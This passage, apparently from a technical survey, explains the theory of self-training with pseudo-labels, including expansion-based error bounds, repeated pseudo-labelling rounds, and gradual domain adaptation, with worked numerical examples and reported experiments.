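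Groups that the teacher systematically mislabels are a particular concern in domain adaptation, where an entire style of drawing may lack a feature the teacher relies on. The teacher's overall error could still be low. Expansion is most useful when the teacher's mistakes are scattered among correct labels, rather than concentrated in separate groups.

### Expansion of the mistakes alone

The full proof uses a weaker condition, which tolerates some isolated mistakes. The target satisfies (q, α)-additive expansion on M if, for every part V of the teacher's mistakes with P(V) > q,

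P(correctly labelled neighbours of V in the same class) > P(V) + α

This additive condition concerns only sets of teacher mistakes, and it exempts sets of probability q or less. The original definition covers every small set in a class, including sets that the teacher labels correctly. If the teacher mislabels only a few woodcuts scattered among correctly labelled ones, the additive condition can hold, because those mistakes can have plenty of correct neighbours. The original definition still fails if the set of all woodcuts is small enough for it to cover, because woodcuts don't expand into other styles.

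The theorem for this condition applies to any student that fits the pseudo-labels well enough, in the sense that

P[S(x) ≠ T(x), or S is inconsistent at x] ≤ Err(T) + α

Its error then satisfies

Err(S) ≤ 2(q + R(S)) + Disagreement − Err(T)

The consistency loss enters the error bound twice. The proof counts every inconsistent example as an error, and these examples also loosen the limit on new mistakes by up to R(S).

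This version lets us calculate how much the isolated woodcuts weaken the bound. Suppose they account for 2 of the 16 percentage points of teacher error, and the other 14 points are mistakes that expand by a factor of 6. Take α = 0. Let V contain all the woodcuts plus other mistakes that make up a share w of all examples. The correctly labelled neighbours of V then make up a share of at least 6w − 0.14, which exceeds V's own share of 0.02 + w once w is above 0.032. So the condition holds with q = 0.02 + 0.032 = 0.052. A perfectly consistent student that disagrees with the teacher on at most 16% of the examples then has an error of at most 10.4%. Without the isolated woodcuts the bound was 6.4%, so 2% of the examples add four percentage points to it.

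The weights in the original objective come from this theorem. If a set of mistakes expands by a factor c, additive expansion holds for a whole range of pairs:

q = β · Err(T)/(c − 1), α = (β − 1) · Err(T)

for any β between 0 and c − 1. For a given student, Wei and colleagues choose β so that β · Err(T) equals the student's disagreement plus its consistency loss. The student then meets the fitting condition exactly, and inserting q into the additive bound gives L(S). If the disagreement and consistency loss are too large for any permitted β, the triangle inequality alone is enough to prove the lemma. The full proof carries out this argument separately for each class and averages the results.

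### From the population to a training set

So far, disagreement and consistency loss have been probabilities over the whole target distribution. A researcher can measure them only on a sample, and a network can fit the sample while behaving differently elsewhere. The finite-sample theorem replaces both with stricter, margin-based measures.

The margin here measures how robust a network's prediction is to changes inside the network. Wei and colleagues perturb all of its layers at once and take the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted label. For disagreement, they count the training examples on which the network's margin for the teacher's label is at most some threshold t₂. For consistency, they take the smallest margin over all permitted variants of an example and count the examples where it is at most t₁. With high probability over the choice of n unlabelled examples,

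Err(S) ≤ (c + 1)/(c − 1) · (share with low teacher-label margin) + 2c/(c − 1) · (share with low consistency margin) − Err(T) + complexity term

The complexity term grows with the size of the network's weights and is proportional to 1/(t₁√n) + 1/(t₂√n), apart from logarithmic factors and a smaller remainder. Quadrupling the data therefore roughly halves it. Higher thresholds also reduce it, but they make more examples count as low-margin. The bound is useful when a network can achieve large margins on most of the data without large weights.

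The theorem is better suited to explaining why the method can work than to giving a numerical guarantee for a particular student. The right-hand side includes the unknown −Err(T), and dropping that term leaves a valid but weak bound. In the running example, a student equal to the true labelling would get 1.4 × 0.16 + 2.4 × 0.001 = 0.226, which is higher than the teacher's error even before adding the complexity term. Fifty labelled drawings might show that the teacher's error is at least 6%, which would reduce the figure to about 17%. The calculation also requires a value for c, which nobody can measure directly on natural images.

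### A test on generated images

To test whether neighbours help correct mistakes, Wei and colleagues returned to the BigGAN images on which they had tested expansion. The teacher was the classifier with 93.74% accuracy, which they had trained on 1,000 images from each of ten classes. They used it to label another 10,000 images per class, then trained a student on these labels with a penalty for inconsistency. The student reached 95.69% accuracy, making almost a third fewer errors than the teacher.

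If the factor of about 3.2 from the expansion test applied to every set of mistakes, the theorem would give an error bound of about 5.7% plus 2.9μ. The student's error is below that, but the comparison is rough because of the test's limits.

They then tested the student on images that the teacher mislabels. They had found these in the earlier search by starting from generated images and looking nearby, and they excluded any that were almost identical to their starting image. The student labelled 67.27% of the rest correctly, and was more likely to be right when the image was closer to its starting point. None of these images were in the student's training set, so the corrections generalised beyond it.

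This fits the mechanism in the proof, but other explanations are possible. The search was for images that mislead one particular classifier, and a newly trained classifier might get many of them right for unrelated reasons. Separating these effects would require testing a student trained on the same pseudo-labels without the consistency penalty, and Wei and colleagues report no such test.

### Six domain-adaptation tasks

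The other experiment adds the parts of the objective one at a time. The six tasks involve digits, traffic signs and small photographs of objects. In MNIST to SVHN, for example, the source images are handwritten digits and the target images are photographs of house numbers.

The simplest student only fits the pseudo-labels. The next version adds virtual adversarial training, which looks for a small change to the image that most alters the prediction and penalises the difference. A further version also perturbs hidden layers, to make consistency on the training set carry over to new images. The full method gradually stops using the pseudo-labels that the student fits worst and trains the student to make confident predictions on those images instead. Wei and colleagues added this last step because a student under pressure to fit a wrong label tends to be unsure about the image, so that small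 changes easily flip its prediction. The table gives accuracy on the target, in per cent:

| Task | Teacher | Pseudo-labels only | + image perturbations | + hidden-layer perturbations | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST to SVHN | 35.8 | 38.3 | 41.7 | 42.5 | 46.8 |
| MNIST to MNIST-M | 57.3 | 60.7 | 79.8 | 81.4 | 93.8 |
| SVHN to MNIST | 85.4 | 92.3 | 97.6 | 97.9 | 98.9 |
| SynDigits to SVHN | 86.3 | 90.6 | 93.4 | 93.8 | 94.8 |
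| SynSigns to GTSRB | 77.8 | 85.7 | 90.5 | 93.0 | 95.4 |
| STL-10 to CIFAR-10 | 58.7 | 62.0 | 62.3 | 63.9 | 67.0 |

Each addition improves accuracy on every task. Image perturbations add 19 points on MNIST to MNIST-M, where the target digits have coloured backgrounds, but only 0.3 points on STL-10 to CIFAR-10. Students that only fit the pseudo-labels also beat their teachers, by 2.5 to 7.9 points. The theorem doesn't directly explain this, since nothing in their training penalises inconsistency. Neural networks may tend towards consistent predictions anyway, which would keep them from copying all of the teacher's mistakes.

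On MNIST to SVHN the teacher is wrong on 64.2% of the target, so it must be wrong on more than a third of at least one class. This violates the theorem's premise, yet the full method still reaches 46.8%. The teacher also violates the premise on MNIST to MNIST-M, where its error is 42.7%, and on STL-10 to CIFAR-10, where its error is 41.3%. The full method removes 85% of the error on the first of these tasks and 20% on the second. The one-third limit is therefore sufficient for the proof but not necessary for improvement in practice. These last two teachers are about equally accurate, so the size of the improvement also depends on much more than the teacher's accuracy.

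For the other three tasks, the average error is low enough that the premise could hold, but checking it requires the error in each class. The lowest possible bound for each of these teachers is 2e²/(1 − e). This is 12.7% for SynSigns to GTSRB, where the student's error is 4.6%, and 5.0% for SVHN to MNIST, where it is 1.1%. On these two tasks, the student does much better than the theorem could guarantee even under the most favourable conditions. On SynDigits to SVHN, the lowest possible bound is 4.3% and the student's error is 5.2%, so the actual bound would have to be higher than 4.3%.

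Wei and colleagues also removed the pseudo-labels and trained a student on the source labels, with penalties for uncertain and inconsistent predictions on the target. This student was less accurate than the teacher on five of the six tasks, and reached only 20.6% on MNIST to SVHN. The exception was STL-10 to CIFAR-10, where it reached 67.6%, slightly better than the full method. So consistency alone usually wasn't enough with this training procedure, and even poor teacher labels were useful.

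Small differences in the table deserve little weight. Most figures come from a single run, although those for the full method are averages of three. Each reported accuracy is the model's best on the target validation set at any point in training. Choosing the stopping point this way requires target labels, which a researcher in this setting would not have. This choice could account for a gain of 0.3 points, though not easily for one of 19.

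### Later uses of the theorem

*Enhancing Counterfactual Classification via Self-Training* (Gao, Biggs and colleagues, 2021) applies the theorem, including its requirement of a good teacher, to decisions for which only one outcome is ever observed. For example, a shop knows whether a customer bought an item at two dollars, but not whether the same customer would have bought it at one. The paper treats the recorded offers as the source domain and a hypothetical randomised trial of all prices as the target. A teacher trained on the records fills in the missing outcomes, and the student fits these with a consistency penalty.

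Their theorem requires an expansion factor above 5 and a teacher that mislabels less than 20% of every class for each possible action. Both conditions are stricter than those of Wei and colleagues, but the bound is the same, and the proof applies the earlier theorem directly. The objective in the later paper's appendix gives disagreement with the teacher a weight of 2c/(c − 1) instead of (c + 1)/(c − 1). With that weight, inserting the true labelling gives a first term larger than the teacher's error, so the stated bound appears to need the original weight.

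In their simulated pricing data, the initial models were wrong on 27% to 36% of outcomes, above the 20% limit. Part of this error was unavoidable because the simulated customers' choices were partly random. Training on pseudo-labels still reduced the error for all three kinds of initial model and all five simulated patterns of demand, for example from 29.2% to 25.6%. Adding the consistency penalty reduced it further in 11 of the 15 cases and increased it in the other four, often by less than the standard error. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the assumptions about expansion and the initial model generally can't be verified, and that a poor initial model could make the results worse. They recommend a model-selection method to guard against this.

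*COSMOS* (2026) applies the same framework to federated learning, where many devices train their own models and share only pseudo-labels with a server. It also assumes that pseudo-label errors are not too common. *Sampling Control for Imbalanced Calibration in Semi-Supervised Learning* (2025) cites the theorem, with c above 3, as a reason to expect that noisy pseudo-labels can help with rare classes. This use needs particular care because the theorem's premise concerns the teacher's worst class, and a teacher trained on few examples of a rare class may well mislabel more than a third of that class.

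## Repeated rounds of pseudo-labelling on one distribution

A student that is more accurate than its teacher can label the same kind of data for another student. Let e₀ be the first teacher's error and eₜ the error of the student after round t. If the premises of Wei and colleagues' theorem hold in every round, then

eₜ₊₁ ≤ 2/(c − 1) · eₜ + 2c/(c − 1) · μ

In the running example, with c = 6 and μ = 0.001, the right-hand side is 0.4 · eₜ + 0.0024. Starting from a teacher error of 0.16, the bound falls to 0.0664, 0.0290 and 0.0140 in the first three rounds. It approaches the one value that the formula leaves unchanged:

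e* = 2cμ/(c − 3) = 0.004

This is also the break-even error for a single round, since at that point another round no longer lowers the bound. Subtracting e* from both sides shows that the excess over e* shrinks by a factor of 2/(c − 1) in each round, so

eₜ ≤ e* + (2/(c − 1))ᵗ · (e₀ − e*)

After six rounds the bound is 0.0046. The first teacher's error appears only in a term that tends to zero, so teachers with 10% and 16% error lead to the same limit. But the theorem still applies only if the first teacher mislabels less than a third of every class, and the teacher's worst-class error restricts c.

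That limit on c relaxes as the labels improve. Small sets expand by larger factors than big ones, so a more accurate teacher allows a larger c in the next round. For the two Gaussian classes, the isoperimetric formula gives valid values of 6, 7.3, 19 and 78 in the first four rounds. The table compares the resulting bounds with those for a fixed c:

| Round | Bound with c = 6 throughout | Bound with c updated |
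|---|---|---|
| 0 (teacher) | 0.160 | 0.160 |
| 1 | 0.0664 | 0.0664 |
| 2 | 0.0290 | 0.0234 |
| 3 | 0.0140 | 0.0047 |
| 4 | 0.0080 | 0.0021 |
| Limit | 0.0040 | 0.0020 |

As c grows, 2cμ/(c − 3) approaches 2μ, so after a few rounds nearly all of the remaining bound comes from examples near the class boundaries. We can't update c this way for real images, because nobody knows how their expansion factor depends on the size of the set.

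Real training also stops short of the exact minimum. Suppose that in each round the student's objective value is at most δ above that of the true labelling. The one-round bound then increases by δ, and the limit increases by (c − 1)/(c − 3) · δ. With c = 6 and δ = 0.01, the limit rises from 0.4% to about 2.1%. The total increase stays bounded because each round shrinks the effect of earlier shortfalls.

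Reusing the same unlabelled sample causes a different problem, because the finite-sample theorem assumes the teacher was chosen before the sample was drawn. From the second round on, the teacher has already trained on that sample. The simplest remedy is to use fresh examples in each round, but dividing a fixed supply equally among six rounds makes the theorem's complexity term about 2.4 (√6) times as large.

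*A Theory of Label Propagation for Subpopulation Shift* (Cai, Gao and colleagues, 2021) credits a revised version of Wei and colleagues' paper with a refined result based on iterative training. Cai and colleagues say this result weakens the bound's dependence on the teacher's target error, but still requires a teacher that is mostly correct on the target and an expansion factor much larger than 1. They regard the need for a mostly correct teacher as a drawback in domain adaptation, where a severe shift can leave the teacher uninformative on the target. The recursion above fits their description of the result. However, the main text of the 2022 version of Wei and colleagues' paper states only the one-round theorem, so the recursion is a derivation from that theorem and may differ from the result they describe.

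### Average error and worst-class error

The theorem alone does not justify repeated rounds, because it assumes a bound on the teacher's error in its worst class but bounds only the student's average error. Before the student can become the next teacher, one has to show that its remaining mistakes are not concentrated in one class.

With two equally common classes, a class's error is at most twice the average, so after the first round of the running example it is at most 2 × 0.0664, or about 0.133. That is below 1/6, so c = 6 remains valid. With ten equally common classes, the same reasoning gives a limit of 0.664, far above the one third that the premise allows. At this average error, the argument justifies c = 6 only if the rarest class makes up at least about 40% of the target, and it guarantees a worst-class error below one third only if that share is at least about 20%.

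For a student that minimises the objective exactly, a further argument closes much of the gap. Expansion is a condition on each class separately, so the lemma Err(S) ≤ L(S) also holds within each class. Now compare the student with a hybrid classifier that gives the true label to every example in class i and copies the student everywhere else. The hybrid can be newly inconsistent only where a permitted change alters an example's true class, which happens for a share of at most μ. Since the hybrid's objective value can't be lower than the student's, class i can't contribute much more to the student's value than it does to the hybrid's. Writing wᵢ for the share of the target in class i, this gives

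Errᵢ(Ŝ) ≤ 2/(c − 1) · Errᵢ(T) + 2c/(c − 1) · μ/wᵢ

where Errᵢ is the error within class i. This is the original bound applied to one class, with μ divided by the size of the class. If there are ten equally common classes and the teacher mislabels 16% of each, the student mislabels at most 6.4% + 2.4% = 8.8% of any class. The premise survives, and c = 6 can stay.

Rare classes are still a problem. For a class that makes up 1% of the target, the bound is 6.4% + 24%, or about 30%, which would limit c to about 3.3 in the next round. Imperfect training also raises the bound, because the shortfall δ is divided by wᵢ too. With ten classes and δ = 0.01, the class bound rises from 8.8% to 18.8%, slightly too high for c = 6. So with many classes, whether the guarantee extends to a second round depends on how close training gets to the minimum. A small labelled sample from each target class, if available,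 would help to check this.

### Self-training on two symmetric classes

Frei and colleagues analyse repeated self-training directly, for a much narrower family of distributions. Their final bound contains no teacher error. They assume two equally common classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, with examples

x = y · m + z

Here m and −m are the centres of the positive and negative classes, and z is random noise in d dimensions. The noise has the same distribution in every direction, is densest at its centre, and satisfies mild conditions on its tails and its density near the centre. Gaussian noise meets these conditions. The best classifier has a flat boundary through the origin at right angles to m, so the task is to find the direction of m.

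The algorithm keeps a weight vector β of length 1 and labels each example x by the sign of ⟨β, x⟩. In every round it labels a fresh batch of unlabelled examples with the current β, takes one small gradient step on a loss such as the logistic loss, and rescales β to length 1. The same model is therefore both teacher and student, and it changes only slightly between rounds.

Multiplying the score ⟨β, x⟩ by its own sign gives its absolute value, so the loss on one example is

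ℓ(|⟨β, x⟩| / σ)

where σ is a fixed scale called the temperature. The absolute value is the example's distance from the boundary, and the loss decreases as that distance grows. Each step therefore rotates the boundary away from nearby examples. The rescaling matters because otherwise the algorithm could reduce the loss just by making β longer, without changing a single label.

An idealised version with unlimited data and very small steps shows why the first teacher's error disappears. Let θ be the angle between β and m. Measured along β, the two class centres lie at ±‖m‖ cos θ, and the noise has the same distribution at every angle. When θ is 90 degrees, the centres coincide and the examples cluster around the boundary. As θ falls, the centres separate, fewer examples lie near the boundary, and the average loss drops steadily until θ reaches zero. The rounds therefore end at the best classifier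 from any starting angle below 90 degrees, and the teacher's accuracy affects only how long this takes.

The loss has an equally low minimum at 180 degrees, where every label is reversed. Unlabelled data provides no way to tell the two minima apart. In the idealised version, a linear teacher with 49% error leads to the best classifier, while one with 51% error leads to its reverse. The process needs labels only to determine which side of 90 degrees it starts on.

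The actual theorem covers finite batches and finite steps, and it asks for a much better teacher. The first teacher's error must be at most

C_err = R²/(72 · C_ℓ · U′)

The constants R and U′ describe the noise, whose density in any two-dimensional projection is at least 1/U′ within distance R of the centre. The constant C_ℓ is 1 for the exponential loss and 2 for the logistic loss. The earlier figure of 0.0016 for Gaussian classes assumes the exponential loss, and the logistic loss halves it.

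This condition also restricts the data, because even the best classifier must have an error of 0.0016 or less. With Gaussian noise, that requires the class centres to be at least 5.9 standard deviations apart. In the running example they are far enough apart, at 9.2, but the teacher doesn't meet the condition. Its boundary is tilted by about 77 degrees, and the condition requires a tilt of at most about 50 degrees.

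Frei and colleagues prove that, with such a teacher, the final classifier's error is with high probability at most ε above the lowest possible error, where ε is any accuracy target chosen in advance. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the algorithm needs about d/ε rounds of 1/ε examples each, or about d/ε² unlabelled examples in total. For d = 100 and ε = 0.01, that is on the order of a million examples, and halving ε quadruples the number.

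The number of labelled examples needed doesn't depend on ε. If the class centres are far enough apart, ordinary supervised training reaches an error of C_err with a number of labelled examples proportional to d. This gives a rough direction, which self-training can then improve using only unlabelled examples, however small ε is.

Frei and colleagues get arbitrarily close to the best classifier, whereas the recursion's error bound stops shrinking at a multiple of μ. But they assume far more structure, with two balanced classes that have mirrored centres and identical round noise. The recursion allows many classes of irregular shape, provided that small sets within them expand.

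### How the angle changes in each round

In Frei and colleagues' theorem, the first teacher is already very accurate. Oymak and Gulcu (2020), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Insights for Semi-supervised Learning with Self-training*, derive a formula that also covers poor teachers. They consider two Gaussian classes with centres at m and −m, where m has length 1 and the noise has standard deviation s in every direction. Their student flips the sign of every example the teacher labels negative, then uses the average of all the examples as its weight vector.

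Let e be the current model's error and θ the angle between its weight vector and m. Let u be the number of unlabelled examples per dimension, and let Λ = √(2/π) · exp(−cos²θ / 2s²). If the model labels every example, then in high dimensions the angle θ′ after the next round satisfies

cot θ′ = (1 − 2e + s · Λ · cos θ) / (s · √(Λ² · sin²θ + 1/u))

A larger cotangent means a smaller angle. The numerator is the part of the new weight vector that points along m. Correct labels increase it and wrong ones reduce it, which gives the term 1 − 2e. The denominator is the part that points in other directions. It combines the effect of the teacher's tilt on the student, Λ² · sin²θ, with the noise from averaging a finite sample, 1/u.

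With unlimited data the noise term vanishes and the formula simplifies to

cot θ′ = cot θ + (1 − 2e) / (s · Λ · sin θ)

The added term is positive whenever e is below one half, so every round helps. This is consistent with the idealised argument for Frei and colleagues' algorithm, although that argument uses a different student.

With a finite sample, the new noise can outweigh the gain. Oymak and Gulcu illustrate their results with 400 dimensions, 20 labelled examples and s = 0.75. A teacher that averages the 20 labelled examples then has an error of about 35%, while the best possible classifier has an error of 9.1%. For three sizes of fresh batch, their formula gives these errors:

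| Round | 40 new examples per round | 400 per round | 1,600 per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (teacher) | 35% | 35% | 35% |
| 1 | 40% | 28% | 22% |
| 2 | 44% | 21% | 13% |
| 3 | 46% | 17% | 11% |
| Limit | 50% | 14.9% | 10.6% |

With 40 examples per round, self-training loses the teacher's accuracy and ends at chance-level error. For this teacher, a round starts to help at about 110 examples. With 1,600 per round, self-training reaches 10.6% error, within 1.5 percentage points of the best possible, even from a teacher excluded by the theorems of both Wei and colleagues and Frei and colleagues. Starting from a teacher with 45% error would lead to the same final error but take more rounds.

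The batch size sets the limit here, as μ does in the recursion. Each round discards the previous weight vector and computes a new average, which adds sampling noise that later rounds never fully remove. Frei and colleagues note that Oymak and Gulcu don't prove convergence to the best classifier, and with a fixed batch size this scheme does fall permanently short of it. The algorithm of Frei and colleagues avoids this by taking small steps, which average out the noise over many batches.

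The calculation requires fresh batches because the formula assumes that the current weight vector is independent of the examples it labels. This would be false if the vector had been computed from those same examples.

Oymak and Gulcu also analyse the common practice of rejecting examples on which the model isn't confident. If the first teacher in the setting with 1,600 examples rejects every example within 0.5 of its boundary, it discards 47% of them, and the share of wrong labels among the rest falls from 35% to 28%. The student's error only falls from 22.2% to 21.9%, much less than the improvement in label accuracy suggests. This is because the accepted examples lie furthest along the teacher's own direction, so they pass on more of its error in direction, and there are fewer of them to average.

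### How mistakes reinforce themselves

Repeated rounds can also make a student worse than its first teacher, and more data does not always prevent this. Suppose the teacher in the earlier example now labels 60% of the isolated cat woodcuts, which make up 2% of the target, as foxes and the other 40% as cats. Suppose also that the woodcuts are so closely connected to one another that giving them different labels would increase inconsistency more than it would reduce disagreement with the teacher.

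The student must then assign one label to the whole group. Labelling them all foxes disagrees with the teacher on 0.8% of the target, while labelling them all cats disagrees on 1.2%. The student therefore labels them foxes, and its error on woodcut cats rises from 60% to 100%. In the next round, the pseudo-labels for this group are all wrong. Switching the group to cats would have added only 0.4 percentage points of disagreement in the first round, but now it adds 2, so further rounds can't undo the mistake.

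If the teacher had mislabelled 40% of the woodcuts, the same process would have corrected every wrong label. Consistency works like a majority vote within each connected group. The premises of Wei and colleagues' theorem exclude isolated groups in which wrong labels are the majority, so every group ends up with correct labels.

Self-training can fail in a different way when the data have a clearer division than the one between the classes. In Frei and colleagues' model, the examples separate only along the direction between the two classes. Suppose the drawings also divide into ink and pencil, independently of the animal, and the two media lie further apart than the two animals. A boundary between ink and pencil then has a lower loss than a boundary between the animals, because fewer drawings lie near it. A teacher that relies mostly on the medium can move towards that boundary, and its pseudo-labels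 become less and less informative about the animal.

Frei and colleagues cite a related 2020 result by Chen and colleagues for data with "spurious" features that have a Gaussian distribution. Through self-training, the model learns to avoid these features, provided that the first teacher doesn't depend on them much. The teacher's error rate alone wouldn't show whether it meets this condition.

The outcome also depends on regularisation, a penalty or restriction that keeps the student's weights small. Oymak and Gulcu study mixtures in which the class centres are spread over a continuous range. Unlabelled data improve the student if there is a gap between the centres of the two classes. They prove that without a gap, self-training with an unregularised least-squares loss gets stuck. Penalising large weights or stopping training early reduces the problem by steering the student towards the directions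 in which the data vary most. This helps only if those directions also separate the classes, which they would not for the ink and pencil drawings.

These failures are hard to detect without target labels. After a few rounds, successive students give nearly the same labels whether they have learned to predict the correct labels, the reversed labels or the artist's medium. From this agreement, the researcher can conclude only that further rounds will change little. Labelled drawings are more informative, though a small sample can miss a small group. Fifty random drawings have a 36% chance of including no woodcut cats.

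When errors spread gradually, the round at which training stops also matters. In the co-training simulations of Balcan and colleagues, the best student came from the middle of the sequence. Under the recursion's premises, there is no reason to stop early, because every round lowers the bound until it reaches e*. A researcher who can't check those premises would do better to keep every round's student and compare them on any available labelled target examples.

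## A chain of teachers across a gradually shifting domain

When every round of self-training uses the same distribution, the first teacher must be useful on the target. Gradual domain adaptation removes this requirement by changing the data from round to round. The researcher with labelled photographs and unlabelled drawings might collect photorealistic paintings, then looser paintings, then shaded sketches. Her photograph classifier labels only the photorealistic paintings. A student trained on those paintings then labels the looser ones, and the chain continues until the last student trains on drawings. The first teacher never labels drawings, so it can be useless on them without harming the chain.

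*Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (Kumar, Ma and Liang, 2020) proved the first error bound for this procedure. One of its datasets, Portraits, contains high-school yearbook photographs labelled by gender. A classifier trained on photographs from 1905 to 1935 is 98% accurate on other photographs from those years, but only 75% accurate on photographs from 1969 to 1973. Self-training directly on the later photographs raises the 75% to 77%, while self-training through the intervening years in order raises it to 84%.

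### Why the student has to change

Kumar and colleagues give a small example in which direct self-training fails completely. Each class is a single point in the plane:

| Domain | Positive class | Negative class |
|---|---|---|
| Source | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) |
| Intermediate | (1, 1/3) | (−1, −1/3) |
| Target | (1, −1/3) | (−1, 1/3) |

The first coordinate identifies the class in all three domains. Suppose the source classifier uses only the second coordinate. It is right on the source and intermediate domains but wrong on every target example, so a student trained directly on the pseudo-labels it gives the target examples learns to swap the classes.

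On the intermediate domain all the pseudo-labels are correct. But the old classifier fits them too, and it fails at the next step, so the student needs a reason to move away from it. That reason comes from a margin loss combined with a limit on the weights. Let m be a linear classifier's score, w·x + b, multiplied by the label (+1 or −1). The ramp loss is

r(m) = min{max(1 − m, 0), 1}

The loss is zero only if the example is on the correct side of the boundary with a score of at least 1, and it never exceeds 1. If the weight vector w has length at most R, an example with a score of 1 lies at least 1/R from the boundary, a distance called the margin.

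With R = 1 and b = 0, the old classifier's scores on the intermediate domain are ±1/3, so its loss there is 2/3. A student with zero loss must have a first weight of at least 0.8 and a second weight between 0 and 0.6, and any such student labels the whole target correctly. Without the limit on w, the student could reach zero loss by tripling the old weights, and it would then mislabel every target example no matter how much data it had.

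The labels must also be hard, meaning +1 or −1. If the teacher supplies probabilities instead, the student can match them exactly by copying the teacher.

### A bound that multiplies the error

Kumar and colleagues measure each shift by the Wasserstein-infinity distance, the smallest d such that one distribution can be turned into the other without moving any example further than d. They compute it for each class and call the larger value ρ. In the plane example, ρ is 2/3 at both steps.

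Let P be the old domain and Q the new one. The theorem requires ρ < 1/R, unchanged class proportions and inputs whose mean squared length is at most B². Let α* be the lowest ramp loss that any permitted classifier can reach on Q. With probability at least 1 − δ, a student trained on n unlabelled examples from Q satisfies

Loss_Q(student) ≤ 2/(1 − ρR) · Loss_P(teacher) + α* + (4BR + √(2 log(2/δ)))/√n

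The proof bounds the teacher's error on the new domain Q using its loss on the old domain P. Moving an example by ρ changes its score by at most ρR, so the teacher can only be wrong on Q about examples that had m ≤ ρR on P. Each of these examples had a loss of at least 1 − ρR on P, so their share is at most Loss_P(teacher)/(1 − ρR). A wrong pseudo-label changes the ramp loss by at most 1. The bound has a factor of 2 because the wrong labels count once when the student fits them and again when the proof converts the student's loss on pseudo-labels into its loss on true labels.

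Repeating the argument over T steps, with β = 2/(1 − ρR), gives

Loss_T(final student) ≤ β^(T+1) · (Loss₀(first teacher) + (4BR + √(2 log(2T/δ)))/√n)

provided that α* is no larger than the first teacher's loss. If that loss is zero and unlabelled data are unlimited, the bound stays at zero, as in the plane example. Any other loss compounds quickly. Suppose each shift is half the margin, so β = 4, and assume α* = 0 and unlimited data. A source loss of 0.1% then gives one-step bounds of 0.4%, 1.6%, 6.4% and 25.6%, and a fifth step takes the bound past 100%.

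Smaller steps reduce β, but never below 2. If the total shift is twice the margin and the steps are equal, the factors are:

| Steps | Shift per step, in margins | Factor per step | Total factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.67 | 6.0 | 216 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 4.0 | 256 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 3.3 | 412 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 2.5 | 9,537 |

Two steps would each equal the margin, which the theorem doesn't allow, so the bound is lowest with the fewest steps it covers.

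The error does grow exponentially for some distributions. Kumar and colleagues place the negative examples at −10 on a line, most positive examples near 1, and a few at −0.1, where a classifier with its boundary at 0 gets them wrong. Some positives then move from 1 to 0.5, and in the next step to −0.1. The Wasserstein-infinity distance limits how far each example moves, here to 0.6 per step, but the number that move can double with each repetition. The student keeps the old boundary because it fits the pseudo-labels best, although a boundary at −5 would be correct in every domain.

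For Gaussian classes, the error need not grow along the chain. Suppose the two class centres lie opposite each other, at least a distance D from the midpoint, and move by at most D/4 per step. If the chain starts near the best source classifier and has unlimited unlabelled data, it reaches the best classifier in every domain. The algorithm in this proof searches for a low-loss boundary close to the previous one, using a loss on unlabelled examples like that of Frei and colleagues. Kumar and colleagues do not prove that ordinary self-training finds this boundary.

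A move of D/4 can rotate the class centres by about 14 degrees, so the two classes can swap places in thirteen steps. The unlabelled target data then look exactly like the unlabelled source data, but every label is reversed. By the two-truths argument, no method could detect the reversal from the source and target alone, so the missing information has to come from the intermediate domains.

### Gradual and direct self-training compared

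Kumar and colleagues compared four methods on three datasets. In the Gaussian dataset, the means and covariances of two 100-dimensional classes change over ten intermediate domains. In rotating MNIST, the source digits are rotated by 0 to 5 degrees and the target digits by 55 to 60, and each image appears at only one angle. The third dataset is Portraits. The table gives target accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs:

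| Method | Gaussian | Rotating MNIST | Portraits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source classifier, no adaptation | 47.7 | 31.9 | 75.3 |
| Self-training on the target only | 49.6 | 33.0 | 76.9 |
| Self-training on all unlabelled data, pooled | 92.5 | 38.0 | 78.9 |
| Gradual self-training | 98.8 | 87.9 | 83.8 |

The pooled method uses the same images as the gradual one but ignores their order, so the 50-point difference on rotating MNIST comes from the order. On Portraits, self-training on the target alone also used fewer unlabelled images.

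Regularisation and hard labels mattered as much as the theory suggests. In a separate experiment on rotating MNIST, the full method reached 83.8% accuracy, compared with 45.8% without the regularisers (dropout and batch normalisation) and 44.1% with soft labels. When the number of images per domain increased from 2,000 to 20,000, the unregularised chain stayed at about 55%, while the regularised one reached between 87% and 93%.

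That last experiment had 20 steps of 3 degrees. Even if the bound only doubled at each step, the smallest possible increase, a source loss of 2% would push it past 100% after six steps. The comparison is rough because the theorem covers linear models and the experiment used neural networks, but errors clearly compounded far more slowly than in the worst case.

### A bound that adds the shifts

Wang, Li and Zhao (2022), in *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation*, replaced the multiplication with addition. They start from how much one fixed classifier's loss can differ between two distributions. Suppose the classifier's output changes at most R times as fast as its input, and the loss at most K times as fast as the output or the label. Then for any two distributions μ and ν,

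|Loss_μ(h) − Loss_ν(h)| ≤ K · √(R² + 1) · W_p(μ, ν)

Here W_p is a Wasserstein distance that averages how far examples and labels move instead of taking the maximum. With p = 1 it is the ordinary average, and larger values of p give more weight to long moves. In their proof, the student matches the teacher's outputs on the whole training sample, so replacing the teacher by the student adds only sampling error. Each step therefore adds a shift term and a sampling term to the previous loss. After T steps,

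Loss_T(final student) ≤ Loss₀(first teacher) + O(TΔ + T/√n) + Õ(1/√(nT))

where O hides constants and Õ also hides logarithmic factors. Δ is the average distance between consecutive domains, so TΔ is the length of the whole path. The term T/√n is the sampling error that builds up from using n examples at each step. The last term reflects the total number of examples along the path, and shrinks as that number grows.

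Under the additive bound, a first teacher with 0.1% loss contributes 0.1%, however long the chain. But the bound also adds a term for the shift along the full path, even if that teacher is perfect and the margin is wide. In the plane example, with the inputs scaled to length 1 as the theorem requires, this term is about 1.6. Since the ramp loss can't exceed 1, the additive bound gives no information here, while the multiplicative bound guarantees zero loss.

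A more serious limitation is that the inequality for a fixed classifier also applies to the first teacher, left unchanged. Its loss on the target is at most

Loss₀(first teacher) + K · √(R² + 1) · W_p(source, target)

The direct distance is never longer than the path, and this expression has no sampling terms, so the additive theorem cannot show that a chain is better than no adaptation. This is unsurprising because the student in its proof copies the teacher on every training example. Evidence that the chain helps has to come from the margin-based theorem and the experiments.

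### The best number of steps

More steps make each shift smaller and provide more data in total, but each one adds its own error. Wang and colleagues look for the best T by minimising

TΔ_max + T/√n + 1/√(nT)

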